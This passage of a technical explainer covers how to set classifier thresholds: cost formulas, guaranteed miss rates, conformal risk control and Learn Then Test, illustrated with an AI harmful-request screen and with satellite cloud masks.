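The live prevalence is also an estimate. If a company labels 1,000 random requests and finds ten harmful ones, the true prevalence could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. The model's score of 0.9 would then become between 0.04 and 0.14.

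### Using the cost formula or minimizing the measured cost

If the company has calibrated probabilities and knows the cost ratio r, it can stop every case with p above 1/(1 + r). This rule needs no further data, and if the costs change, the company only has to recalculate the threshold. However, the rule depends entirely on the probabilities being well calibrated near that threshold.

Alternatively, the company can try every possible threshold on held-out cases, add up the cost of the errors at each, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. This works without calibration because only the order of the scores matters. However, the held-out cases must have the same proportions of positives and harmless cases as live use. The company must also repeat the search whenever those proportions or the error costs change.

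The scikit-learn example *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* demonstrates this search. It uses the German loan data whose cost table Elkan criticized, with 700 good loans and 300 bad ones, and makes approving a bad loan five times as costly as refusing a good one. The page gives the theoretical threshold for a calibrated model as 1/5, but that is the odds at which the two choices cost the same, and the corresponding probability is 1/6. The error matters little at high cost ratios, but at a ratio of 1 it would give a threshold of 1, and the bank would approve everyone.

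At the default threshold of 0.5, the errors on the test loans cost 209. The search found a threshold of 0.03, which reduced the cost by about a third, to 143. The library's default split puts 250 loans in the test set, 75 of them bad, so refusing every applicant would have cost 175, less than using the default threshold.

The chosen threshold of 0.03 is far below 1/6, probably because the classifier was overconfident. It is a series of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before, and Singh and colleagues note that the raw probabilities from this type of model tend to cluster near 0 and 1. Many bad loans would then get probabilities well below 1/6, and only a very low threshold would catch them. The search would have compensated for this poor calibration without anyone measuring it.

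Such a search goes wrong if it uses the cases that trained the classifier. In scikit-learn's test, the measured cost was close to zero over a wide range of thresholds because the classifier had nearly memorized the training loans. The search's choice of 0.25 from that range was therefore almost arbitrary. The better result came from five-fold cross-validation, which divides the training data into fifths and scores each fifth with a classifier trained on the other four.

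Having few positives also makes the measured cost unreliable. With 100 harmful requests in the held-out data and a cost ratio of 100, each extra miss adds about 3% to the example screen's total cost, so the lowest-cost threshold can shift a lot by chance. The true cost changes slowly near its minimum, so a moderate error in the threshold raises it only slightly. The measured cost at the chosen threshold is still likely to be too low, because the search selected that threshold partly by chance. The test set gives a less biased estimate.

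### Guaranteeing a miss rate

A company that caps its miss rate (the Neyman-Pearson criterion) needs the cap to hold for future cases as well as for its sample. If it chooses the highest threshold that meets the cap in the sample, the true miss rate will exceed the cap about half the time, because a sample is about as likely to understate the miss rate as to overstate it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this method in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using a 5% cap and simulated scores from two normal distributions with the same separation as those of the example screen. They generated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 cases they wanted to catch. The true miss rate at the chosen threshold was above 5% in about half of the datasets, and cross-validation did no better.

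Their solution is to rank the held-out positives by score and leave a margin. Suppose there are n of them and the system stops every case that scores at least as high as the j-th lowest. The probability that the true miss rate exceeds a cap of α is then at most the probability of getting fewer than j successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability α:

Σ (from i = 0 to j − 1) of C(n, i) × α^i × (1 − α)^(n − i)

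Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The company picks the largest j that keeps this sum below the risk it will accept, such as 5%. The scores don't have to be probabilities or follow any particular distribution.

The most cautious choice is j = 1, which puts the threshold at the lowest-scored positive. With a 5% cap on missed positives, this threshold is too high only if every positive in the sample scores above the 5th percentile of all positives. Each one has a 95% chance of doing so, so the chance that all n do is 0.95^n, which falls below 5% when n reaches 59. A cap of 1% requires 299 positives (0.99^n ≤ 0.05), and a cap of 0.1% requires 2,995. The number required is roughly three divided by the cap. With fewer positives, no choice of j gives the guarantee, because even the lowest score in the sample has more than a 5% chance of being too high.

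If 1% of requests are harmful, a company would have to label about 5,900 random requests to find 59 harmful ones and about 29,900 to find 299. Its staff could write harmful requests instead, but the guarantee would then apply only to requests like theirs.

A small sample also leads to more false alarms, because it needs a larger margin. These are the results for the example screen with a 5% cap and 95% confidence:

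| Harmful examples held out | Threshold set at | Average true miss rate | Harmless requests stopped at that miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | lowest score | 1.7% | 55% |
| 200 | 5th lowest | 2.5% | 48% |
| 500 | 17th lowest | 3.4% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 39th lowest | 3.9% | 41% |
| Unlimited | exact 5% point | 5.0% | 36% |

With 1,000 harmful examples instead of 59, the company would avoid refusing about 14% of its harmless requests. It can weigh that benefit against the cost of finding and labelling more examples.

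Sometimes there are no more positive examples to find. Tong and colleagues applied their method to a project to predict state-led mass killings. The data had 6,365 observations, and a mass killing began the following year in only 60 of them. The method uses half of the positives to train the classifier, which leaves 30 for setting the threshold. Thirty positives are enough for a 10% cap on the miss rate at 95% confidence, but not for a 5% cap. Tong and colleagues suggested that a 20% cap at 90% confidence might be reasonable if political scientists wanted to keep the false-alarm rate below 40%.

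### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee and needs fewer positives. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from any loss that has a known maximum B and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. With n calibration cases, the developer chooses the least cautious setting that satisfies

(n × average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

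The extra B counts the next case as if it had the worst possible loss. To cap the miss rate, the developer uses only positive cases and counts each miss as a loss of 1, so the condition becomes (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. If the threshold is set at the lowest score among the positives, 19 positives are enough for a 5% cap and 99 for a 1% cap.

If the next harmful request comes from the same source as the 19 in the sample, its score is equally likely to have any of the 20 possible ranks. The request therefore has a 1-in-20 chance of scoring below the other 19 and getting through.

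That 5% is an average over all the samples of 19 that the company might have drawn, but the company has only one. The chance that its threshold has a true miss rate above 5% is 0.95^19, or 38%, and the chance that the miss rate is above 10% is 14%. With the ranked method and 59 positives, the chance that the true miss rate is above 5% is at most 5%.

More data makes such violations smaller but not rare. With 299 positives, conformal risk control would set the threshold at the 15th lowest score, and the chance of a true miss rate above 5% would be about 47%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. With that many cases and a target error rate of 10%, the true rate usually lies between 8% and 12%.

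Experiments with medical images show the same spread. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images of the gut to set a threshold for marking polyps, with a 10% cap on the average share of polyp pixels the system missed. They repeated this with 1,000 random divisions of the data. The measured miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, more than four in ten divisions would have exceeded the cap.

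A guarantee that holds on average suits an organization that sets many thresholds, such as a supplier that calibrates one for each of 1,000 customers, because the errors balance out across them. A company that has only one threshold and must satisfy a regulator needs a guarantee that holds with high probability.

Conformal risk control also requires that the loss never rise as the system becomes more cautious. The miss rate meets this condition, since lowering the threshold never catches fewer positives. Contamination, the share of passed requests that are harmful, may not meet it. If a screen passes 100 requests, two of them harmful, and a lower threshold stops 50 of the harmless ones, contamination rises from 2% to 4%. Total cost can also rise, because more caution brings more false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss breaks this condition, the procedure can miss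 its target by almost any amount.

One repair is to replace the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but is useful only if the loss already nearly meets the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes a more general approach, showing that the guarantee depends on stability, which means roughly that leaving out one calibration case hardly affects the loss at the chosen setting. Losses that never rise with caution are one way to get stability, but there are others.

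### Testing candidate thresholds

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that works for any measure of error, so a developer can use it for contamination. The developer lists candidate thresholds and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its error rate is above the limit. A threshold is acceptable only if the test rejects that hypothesis. The developer can then choose any acceptable threshold, such as the one that passes the most cases, and the true error rate will be within the limit with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it.

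Suppose the example company wants contamination below 0.5%, with 95% confidence. It labels 1,000 requests, its screen passes 833 of them, and two of those turn out to be harmful, a contamination of 0.24%. But if the true rate were 0.5%, the company would still see two or fewer harmful requests 21% of the time, so it can't accept the threshold. With three times as much data, 2,500 requests would pass, and about five would be harmful. If the true rate were 0.5%, the chance of seeing five or fewer would be 1.5%, which is below the 5% limit.

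Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. The developer can divide δ by the number of candidates, but with 1,000 candidates this makes each test extremely strict. Alternatively, the developer can fix an order before looking at the calibration data, starting with the thresholds most likely to pass, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ. The most cautious threshold can be a poor place to start, because the system may answer too few cases at that threshold for the test to show anything. In a test on photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds at which the classifier would have answered fewer than 25 times.

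Learn Then Test can also enforce several limits at once. In another experiment, the system had to flag no more than 5% of familiar images as unfamiliar. For the images it accepted, it had to give a set of possible labels that left out the true one no more than 1% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues allowed a 10% risk of breaking either limit, and one version of the method broke a limit in 10% of 1,000 random divisions of the data. If a company set limits on both misses and false alarms and no threshold met them, the method would return no threshold, a sign that the company needed a better classifier or looser limits.

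### A benchmark on 15 datasets

Singh and colleagues tested these ideas on 15 public datasets, including card fraud, truck breakdowns and hospital readmissions. Positives made up between 0.17% and 30% of each dataset. They combined seven types of classifier with three treatments of the probabilities (none, Platt scaling and isotonic regression) and ran each combination ten times on each dataset, for 3,150 runs. A miss cost 10 and a false alarm cost 1.

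One study used conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of plausible labels: "positive", "harmless", both or neither. The developer chooses an error rate, here 10%, and the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time on average. If the set had exactly one label, the system acted on that label; otherwise, it deferred the case to a reviewer.

With standard conformal prediction, the prediction sets for positives contained the true label only 30.5% of the time on average. In the truck data, where 1.7% of cases were failures, the figure fell to 0.8% with some classifiers. The sets still met the 90% guarantee overall, which is possible even when nearly every rare case is wrong. A class-conditional version, which calibrates positives and harmless cases separately, raised the average for positives to 92.2%. This is the benchmark's most convincing result, because it held for all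 seven types of classifier and the theory predicts it.

The results on cost are much less reliable. In their text, Singh and colleagues report that with reviews at 0.5 each, their deferral system cost 0.313 per case, compared with 0.510 for the cost-formula threshold and 0.682 for a threshold of 0.5. But their results table lists 0.340 for the cost-formula threshold and only 0.021 for the deferral system, which deferred 71.9% of cases. At 0.5 each, those reviews alone would cost an average of 0.36 per case, so the 0.021 evidently excludes them. Including them raises the deferral system's cost to 0.38, more than the 0.340 for using the cost-formula threshold alone. If the table's figures are right, deferral saves money only when a review costs less than about 0.44.

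Other figures from Singh and colleagues also raise doubts. They report that when a miss costs 50, deferral is worthwhile for reviews that cost up to 4.35. But a review can be worth more than a false alarm, which costs 1, only if the system would otherwise choose badly between passing and stopping, so the probabilities behind the comparison threshold were probably poorly calibrated. They also write that isotonic regression reduced deferrals on random forests, but their table shows deferrals rising from 26.2% to 41.3%.

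The comparison also left out the most obvious alternative, the two-threshold rule based on costs. With these costs and a perfect reviewer, that rule would defer cases with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.5. The conformal system's deferrals depended instead on the 10% error rate, which has no direct connection to the cost of a review. Some datasets were also very small. The oil-spill data contained about 50 positives, so a 20% calibration set would have had about ten, and Singh and colleagues advise special methods for fewer than 50.

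### What can break a guarantee

All these guarantees require future cases to resemble the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an upper limit on how much the average loss can rise when they don't, but it depends on the sum of the differences between the new case's distribution and that of each calibration case. With 1,000 calibration cases whose distributions each differ from the new case's by only 0.1%, the limit on the miss rate rises by 100 percentage points and so no longer rules out any miss rate. A developer who knows how the mix of cases has changed can give more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common. Drift over time requires continued monitoring.

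A guaranteed miss rate still holds if only the prevalence changes, because the ranked method uses only positives. The change does affect contamination and any threshold based on the old probabilities.

Even when nothing changes, a guarantee for all positives together may not hold for each kind. *A Gentle Introduction* describes a system that meets a 90% target by always being right about one group, which makes up 90% of the cases, and always wrong about the other. Similarly, a screen with a 10% miss rate could catch every harmful request in English and miss every one in another language. The developer can calibrate each group separately, but then each group needs its own 59 positives for a 5% cap on its miss rate.

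The labels also have to be right. Suppose the labellers overlook one harmful request in ten. Those requests are probably subtle, so the screen is likely to give them low scores too. If the screen misses 5% of the harmful requests that labellers recognize and half of those they don't, its true miss rate is 9.5%, not the calculated 5%. Labelling harmless requests as harmful causes false alarms. If one harmless request with a very low score is included among 59 harmful ones, the threshold drops to that score, and the screen stops almost everything.

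### How much data each method needs

The number of labelled positives usually determines which methods are possible, since harmless cases are easy to find. In the table below, the counts for guaranteed miss rates follow from the formulas, while the advice on calibration and on minimizing measured cost is a rule of thumb.

| Positives held out for setting the threshold | Suitable methods |
|---|---|
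| Fewer than 19 | Platt scaling and the cost formula, as a provisional threshold; no guarantee of a 5% miss rate |
| 19 to 58 | The same, or conformal risk control for a 5% miss rate on average |
| 59 to 298 | Ranked positives for a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence; from 99, conformal risk control for 1% on average; minimizing measured cost by cross-validation, with a separate test set |
| 299 to about 1,000 | Ranked positives for a 1% miss rate with 95% confidence; isotonic regression, after checking the probabilities near the threshold |
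| More than about 1,000 | Any of these methods, with smaller margins; separate thresholds for different groups; Learn Then Test for several limits at once |

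## Coverage against cloud contamination in satellite measurements

Satellites that observe the Earth's surface need cloud screening, and its designers also have to trade coverage against contamination. The positive cases are cloudy pixels, so a miss leaves cloud in the data and a false alarm discards a clear view. Positives are far more common than harmful requests in the company example. Thompson, Green and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid spectral cloud screening onboard aircraft and spacecraft*, cite estimates that clouds cover at least 54% of the land and 68% of the oceans.

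### What a missed cloud does to a measurement

A satellite records light at several wavelengths, and a program uses that light to estimate conditions on the ground or in the air, such as temperature, dust or carbon dioxide. It does this by working out which conditions would have produced the light. Scientists call the estimate a retrieval.

Many satellite retrievals assume that no cloud is in view. Cloud tops are usually colder than the ground, so a missed cloud makes the ground seem too cold. Clouds also reflect sunlight, and the extra light can make measurements of aerosol (small particles in the air, such as dust and smoke) too high. Gas measurements depend on how much light the gas absorbed. When a cloud reflects sunlight before it reaches the ground, the light passes through less of the gas, so there seems to be less gas than there is.

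Suppose the ground is at 300 K (27°C) and an undetected cloud at 260 K fills a tenth of the pixel. The retrieved temperature will be roughly 4 K too low. Averaging over many pixels reduces random noise but doesn't remove this error, because nearly all missed clouds make the retrieved temperature too low. If 2% of the pixels that pass the screen contain cloud and the retrieved temperature for each is 10 K too low, the average will be 0.2 K too low regardless of the number of pixels.

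A stricter screen lets through less cloud but loses more data, and the lost data are not a random sample. In a hypothetical month, 12 afternoons are clear with the ground at 30°C, six are partly cloudy at 26°C, and 12 are overcast at 22°C. The true average is 26°C. A strict screen that keeps only the clear afternoons gives an average of 30°C. A looser one that also uses the gaps between clouds on the partly cloudy afternoons gives 28.7°C. No threshold can eliminate this error, called clear-sky bias, because the overcast afternoons have no clear pixels to keep.

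The clear-sky average is too high by day but too low at night, when clouds keep the ground warm. Missed clouds make the average too low at any hour, so the two errors partly cancel by day and add up at night. A threshold that seems to work well in daytime tests may therefore do worse at night.

A strict cloud screen can even discard measurements of the aerosol a scientist wants to study. Suppose the aerosol optical depth, a measure of how much light airborne particles block, is 0.1 on nine days and 2.0 on the tenth, when a dust storm passes. The ten-day average is 0.29. If the screen mistakes the dust for cloud and discards the tenth day, coverage falls by a tenth, but the average falls by about two-thirds, to 0.1.

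### Different masks for different measurements

A cloud mask is a map that marks each pixel as cloudy or clear. Remer, Mattoo and colleagues (2012), in *Retrieving aerosol in a cloudy environment*, distinguish three kinds, which treat the doubtful pixels differently:

| Purpose of the mask | Cloud edges and fragments | Thick dust or smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Studying clouds | Not cloudy | Not cloudy |
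| Measuring the surface | Cloudy | Cloudy |
| Measuring aerosol | Cloudy | Not cloudy |

Cloud researchers need a mask that flags only pixels that are certainly cloud, so it doesn't flag the ragged edges of clouds. Researchers who measure the surface need one that flags anything obscuring it, including dust. An aerosol scientist would get data full of cloud fragments with the first mask and lose the dust storms with the second.

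Remer and colleagues compare the masks on an image of the Atlantic taken on 2 July 2010 by MODIS, an instrument on NASA's Terra satellite. Thick dust from northern Africa had spread over a field of small clouds. The standard mask marked almost the whole left third of the image as cloudy. The aerosol mask marked the dust as clear and identified usable gaps between the clouds, but in the upper left corner it rejected some pixels that the standard mask had accepted.

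Changing a single threshold could not turn one of these masks into the other, because they use different evidence. The aerosol mask relies mainly on texture, because dust can be as bright as cloud but is usually smoother. It calculates how much brightness varies across a square of nine pixels, each half a kilometre wide, and marks the centre pixel as cloudy if the variation is above a set limit. It then moves one pixel along and repeats the test.

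The texture test produces some false alarms by design. A lone cloudy pixel appears in nine of these overlapping squares, so the mask can reject up to eight clear neighbours. Remer and colleagues accept this loss because they want to remove some of the pixels next to each cloud.

The definition of "cloudy" can also affect the trade-off between coverage and contamination. Zugarini, Sgattoni and Sgheri (2025), in *Machine Learning for Cloud Detection in IASI Measurements*, trained a classifier for an infrared instrument on European weather satellites. Each reading covers a circle about 12 km across. They labelled a reading as clear if clouds covered less than 10% of the circle, although earlier researchers had allowed none. The stricter definition would have left too few clear examples, especially in regions where the sky is nearly always partly cloudy. But a classifier that reproduced these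 labels perfectly would still pass readings with 9% cloud, and its contamination rate would be zero because those readings are labelled clear.

### From 400 pixels to one measurement

The MODIS aerosol program does not produce a value for every pixel. It groups pixels into boxes of 20 by 20 and makes one measurement per box, which covers an area 10 km wide directly below the satellite. Remer and colleagues work through an example over the ocean:

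| Step | Pixels left |
|---|---|
| Start with the whole box | 400 |
| Remove the 225 pixels marked as cloudy | 175 |
| Drop the brightest quarter and the darkest quarter of the rest | 87 |

The program averages the remaining 87 pixels and estimates the aerosol from that average. Those are only 22% of the pixels, but the box still has a measurement. Remer and colleagues therefore count coverage in boxes, and define "availability" as the share of all boxes available for a retrieval.

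Dropping the brightest quarter protects against clouds that the mask missed. Suppose clear ocean reflects 5% of the light, and ten of the 175 pixels contain undetected cloud that reflects 30%. The average over all 175 would be 6.4%, more than a quarter too high. The ten cloudy pixels are the brightest, so dropping the top quarter removes them all. If 60 of the 175 were cloudy, about 16 would remain among the 87 pixels kept, and the average would be almost double the true value. The method works only if the mask has removed most of the cloud. Dropping the darkest quarter protects against possible cloud shadows.

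The program drops half of the pixels that passed the mask, however clear they are, but 87 pixels give nearly as good an average as 175. Over land, where bright surfaces cause more problems, it drops the brightest 50% and the darkest 20%.

But a box over the ocean needs at least ten pixels at the end, so about 20 have to pass the mask. One more false alarm makes almost no difference in a box with 175 clear pixels, but it can lose the whole measurement in a box with only 20. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on how many other clear pixels are in the box, which a fixed penalty per error doesn't capture.

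With enough small pixels, a box can be 95% cloudy and still give a measurement. Remer and colleagues repeated the analysis with coarser pixels, and with pixels 8 km wide they lost 70% to 85% of the measurements available with half-kilometre pixels viewed from directly above. A large pixel is more likely to contain some cloud, which makes the whole pixel unusable. Finer pixels improved coverage without tolerating more cloud, which moving a threshold cannot do.

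### When a false alarm deletes the data for good

Scientists on the ground can correct a cloud mask that rejects too much, because they still have the original data, but they can't recover a clear image that a spacecraft deleted before transmission. Spacecraft screen images on board because imaging spectrometers, which record hundreds of wavelengths for every pixel, produce about a billion bits a second, more than the spacecraft can store or send to Earth. Deleting cloudy images makes room for clear ones. A false alarm is worse than a missed cloud in this setting, because a missed cloud only takes up some storage and transmission time, and a better mask can remove it later on the ground.

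Thompson and colleagues set the screen by minimizing

expected loss = α_FP × P(clear and deleted) + α_FN × P(cloudy and kept)

where α_FP is the penalty for deleting a clear pixel and α_FN is the penalty for keeping a cloudy one. This is the same cost rule as before, but with the larger cost on the false alarm. If α_FN is 1 and α_FP is 100, the system should delete a pixel only when the probability of cloud exceeds 100/101, or 99%. The company in the earlier example, which considered a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, refused requests with a probability of harm above 1%.

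The instrument is too fast to calculate a probability for each pixel, so operators work out brightness limits in advance and upload them. One limit is for blue light and the other for shortwave infrared. Clouds are bright in both, snow is bright only in blue, and bare ground is much dimmer than cloud in blue. The screen marks a pixel as cloudy only if it exceeds both limits. For an image that contains both snow and cloud, the best limits in the instrument's raw units were:

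| Penalty for deleting a clear pixel | Sun 18° from overhead (blue, infrared) | Sun 45° from overhead (blue, infrared) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,800 and 10,000 | 9,400 and 8,700 |
| 1,000 | 15,500 and 11,500 | 12,200 and 9,800 |

(The penalty is written as α_FN in the passage that gives these limits, but the definition of the loss and the figure show it is α_FP.) With a higher penalty, the screen deletes only the brightest clouds. When the sun is lower, everything is dimmer, so the limits have to fall even though the penalties haven't changed.

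How a screen combines its tests also depends on which error is worse. The onboard screen calls a pixel cloudy only if it exceeds every limit, while the MODIS aerosol mask rejects a pixel if any one test detects cloud. The MODIS rule catches more cloud but also rejects more clear pixels. If each of 15 independent tests wrongly flagged 1% of clear pixels, together they would flag 14%.

The right penalties depend on the mission. For large-scale studies of the atmosphere, where losing one clear image matters little, Thompson and colleagues suggest equal penalties for deleting clear data and keeping cloudy data. For scheduled observations of important targets, they suggest making the penalty for deleting clear data 100,000 times as high as the penalty for keeping cloudy data.

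The researchers tested the method on 507 aircraft images in which they had marked every cloud by hand, then simulated a year of its use on the International Space Station. At one false alarm per 100,000 blocks of pixels, screening would have reduced the data by about 60%, which is more than 90% of the greatest possible reduction. Even very cautious thresholds removed most of the cloud, because thick cloud looks very different from most ground.

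The test was easier than real use in several ways. The screen deletes a whole block if more than a set share of it, usually 25%, is cloudy. A deleted block counted as a false alarm only if less than 5% of it was cloud, so deleting a block that was 70% clear didn't count as an error. Thompson and colleagues also left out most images with sun glint and all images of White Sands in New Mexico, where the gypsum is bright at every wavelength. The rate of one in 100,000 is therefore weak evidence of how the screen performs on partly cloudy blocks or unusually bright ground.

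Sandford, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Global cloud property models for real-time triage on board visible–shortwave infrared spectrometers*, extended the method to the whole globe. They used 102 images from Hyperion, an earlier NASA instrument, and three brightness limits instead of two. In one of these images, they show how the penalty changes the amount deleted:

| Penalty for deleting a clear pixel | Probability of cloud above which deletion pays | Share of pixels deleted |
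|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 16.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 8.5% |

The probabilities follow from the cost rule, with a penalty of 1 for keeping a cloudy pixel. Raising the penalty for deleting a clear pixel from 10 to 1,000 cut deletions by about two-thirds. These figures come from a single image and count cloudy and clear pixels together, so they don't show how many clear pixels the higher penalty saved.

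Sandford and colleagues also set different limits for different latitudes. Snow looks more like cloud than any other ground does, so limits that are safe in the Arctic are needlessly cautious in the tropics. When they recalculated the limits 102 times, leaving out a different image each time, the limits stayed the same. This suggests no single image determined the result, though 102 images cannot include every kind of bright ground.

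### How the screen performed in orbit

NASA has used this method on EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station that maps minerals in the dry regions where most airborne dust originates. EMIT began observing in July 2022. *On-orbit calibration and performance of the EMIT imaging spectrometer* (Thompson, Green and colleagues, 2024) reports that it had recorded more than 60,000 scenes, screening for clouds and compressing the data on board.

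Before launch, Sandford and colleagues predicted that screening would at least double the amount of useful data. Their original table listed increases of about 200%, which would mean three times as much data. Sandford, Thompson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Corrigendum to Global cloud property models for real-time triage* that these figures are the total return compared with no screening, so 200% means twice as much.

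The corrected table appears to contain another mistake, with its figures shifted down by one row. If a fraction c of the data is cloudy and the screen is perfect, the return is 1/(1 − c). That gives 238% for the whole mission (58% cloud), 286% for the tropics (65%) and 233% for the middle latitudes (57%). The table instead lists 204%, 238% and 285%, so the intended prediction for the whole mission was probably 238%. The close match to the formula also suggests that the prediction assumed a perfect screen, which makes it an upper limit.

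The results in orbit were more modest. *EMIT's Onboard Data Analysis* (Thompson, Green and colleagues, 2022) charts the useful data per transmitted byte from 10 August to 15 September 2022. The chart's scale runs from 100%, the yield without screening, to 140%, so the gain was apparently no more than 40%.

Part of the shortfall may be because EMIT observes dry regions, which have fewer clouds. If only 25% of the data were cloudy, even a perfect screen would give a return of 133%. The screen also keeps any segment with up to 25% cloud. Thompson and colleagues list "popcorn clouds" (small, scattered clouds) and arid land as particular difficulties. They show one false positive but don't report error rates.

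False alarms are especially hard to count when a spacecraft screens images on board, because it deletes the images it rejects. Scientists can find missed clouds in the images it transmits, but they can't find wrongly rejected images unless it keeps some of its rejects. Operators should therefore have the spacecraft transmit a small random sample of them.

There is better evidence on a closely related filter. EMIT's ground system uses brightness limits to mark clouds, and a slightly simpler version runs in orbit. Lee, Kiper and colleagues (2025), in *SpecTf*, compared the ground filter with a small neural network that examines a pixel's whole spectrum:

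| | Cloudy pixels caught | Clear pixels wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| EMIT's ground filter | 22.4% | 1.2% |
| SpecTf | 94.4% | 3.9% |

If half of the data were cloudy, an on-board screen with the ground filter's error rates would raise the clear share of the data it kept only from 50% to 56%. That relative gain of 12% would be within the range on EMIT's chart. But this is not a direct test of the on-board screen, and the pixels were probably harder to classify than average, because they included thin, high clouds and because Lee and colleagues chose more than half of the scenes in their dataset to correct an earlier model's mistakes.

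SpecTf is far better than the old filter for use on the ground. With equal numbers of cloudy and clear pixels, it would catch 72 more of every 100 cloudy pixels and wrongly mark 2.7 more of every 100 clear ones. That is worthwhile unless losing a clear pixel is more than about 27 times as bad as keeping a cloudy one. The old filter would be better with the penalties of 100 or 1,000 that Sandford and colleagues considered for use on board. SpecTf might still be better there with a higher threshold, since Lee and colleagues chose its threshold of 0.52 to maximize F1, which doesn't account for the harm of permanently deleting clear pixels.

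### How cloud errors reach the final product

A cloud mask's error rates matter because they affect the final measurement. In *Stability of cloud detection methods for Land Surface Temperature*, Bulgin, Maidment and colleagues (2024) studied a 25-year record of land temperature that combines data from four successive satellite instruments.

A mask that always let through the same amount of cloud would make every year too cold by about the same amount, and the warming trend would still be right. But if cloudy pixels read 10 K too cold and their share of the accepted pixels rose from 2% to 5% over a decade, the record would show a false cooling of 0.3 K. Under the Global Climate Observing System's requirements, that is the largest drift per decade at which such a record is still considered usable. A new instrument can easily change the amount of contamination, because it records different wavelengths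 or comes with its own mask.

Bulgin and colleagues tested three cloud masks at four sites with years of ceilometer measurements. A ceilometer is a ground instrument that points straight up and measures the height of the lowest cloud. They used only satellite readings taken within 1 km and 30 seconds of a ceilometer reading. They tracked two errors over time: the share of pixels marked clear that contained cloud, and the share of clear pixels that the mask rejected.

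Of the 12 combinations of mask and site, only two were stable in both errors, and another five were stable only in the share of clear pixels rejected. This instability could change the temperature trend by up to 0.73 K per decade in either direction, more than twice the permitted drift. Three of the sites are in the Arctic, where snow makes clouds hard to detect, so the average over all land may be less affected. But Bulgin and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had checked the stability of cloud detection in any climate record, so other records may have the same problem.

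One of the three masks calculates the probability that a pixel is clear, with a method long used for records of sea surface temperature. It applies Bayes' theorem in the same way as the earlier conversion from scores to probabilities, but takes the prior probability of cloud from a weather model instead of using a fixed prevalence. Bulgin and colleagues keep this prior between 0.5 and 0.95 so that the weather model alone can't determine the result. A physical simulation predicts the light from clear ground. The light expected from clouds comes from a table prepared in advance, because simulating every possible cloud would take too long.

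Suppose the weather model gives a 60% chance of cloud, and a clear pixel is five times as likely as a cloudy one to produce the observed light. The odds of a clear sky are (0.4/0.6) × 5, or 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. Bulgin and colleagues accept pixels above 50%, so they would keep this one. By the cost rule, a 50% threshold treats a missed cloud and a lost clear pixel as equally bad. A scientist who thought a missed cloud nine times as bad would require a probability above 90% and would reject the pixel. The higher threshold would reduce contamination but not necessarily make it stable.

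The threshold that misclassifies the fewest pixels can also be the wrong choice for later uses of the images. In *Assessing the Impact of Threshold on Cloud Masking Algorithms for Downstream Tasks* (ICLR machine-learning conference, 2026), Fugihara, de Souza and colleagues varied the thresholds of two widely used cloud masks, then used another program to divide the masked images into separate objects. The thresholds that gave the most accurate masks did not necessarily give the best division into objects. More aggressive masks removed more of the uncertainty due to clouds but also more useful information.

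Where the errors fall can matter as much as how many there are. Lee and colleagues compared SpecTf with two other machine-learning models, and all three had F1 scores between 0.947 and 0.956. But in one difficult scene, the other two produced vertical streaks of false and missed cloud, because the instrument's wavelengths vary slightly across the image. A program looking for roads or field boundaries in that scene would probably have more trouble with streaks than with the same number of scattered errors.

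### Letting users choose their own cut-off

A data provider can publish a graded cloud mask instead of choosing one threshold for everyone. The standard MODIS mask has four grades: clear, probably clear, probably cloudy and cloudy. Remer and colleagues describe another four-grade mask, developed for the GOES-R weather satellites. It runs 15 tests and marks a pixel as cloudy if any of them detects cloud. It then relabels a cloudy pixel as "probably cloudy" if it is next to a non-cloudy one, and a clear pixel as "probably clear" if its surroundings are too uneven. Users can also see the result of each test.

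Suppose a provider grades 1,000 pixels, and a check against ground instruments shows how many in each grade are really cloudy:

| Grade | Pixels | Really cloudy | Coverage if this is the last grade accepted | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 300 | 3 | 30% | 1% |
| Probably clear | 150 | 15 | 45% | 4% |
| Probably cloudy | 150 | 90 | 60% | 18% |
| Cloudy | 400 | 388 | 100% | 50% |

A climate scientist might accept only the first grade, while someone tracking a dust storm as it happens might accept the first two. The decision to add a grade should depend on the share of cloudy pixels in that grade, not on the contamination of the total. Adding the "probably clear" pixels raises total contamination only from 1% to 4%, but one in ten of the added pixels is cloudy. Since that means nine clear pixels for each cloudy one, a user should add them only if a missed cloud is less than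 nine times as bad as a lost clear pixel.

The grades are useful for this only if somebody has measured how often each one is wrong. "Probably clear" in the GOES-R mask means a pixel failed a uniformity test, and doesn't correspond to a known probability. Of the pixels with that grade, 5% could be cloudy over the ocean and 30% over snow. Using grades also requires keeping all the data, so they cannot replace the decision about what to delete on board.

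### What carries over to AI screening

The case for a separate mask for each purpose also applies to AI. A company might use the same harm score to block requests, pick cases for human review and close accounts. Wrongly closing an account is hard to undo, like deleting a clear image, so the company should close accounts only when it is nearly certain. Mistakenly sending a case to review takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, so the threshold for review can be much lower.

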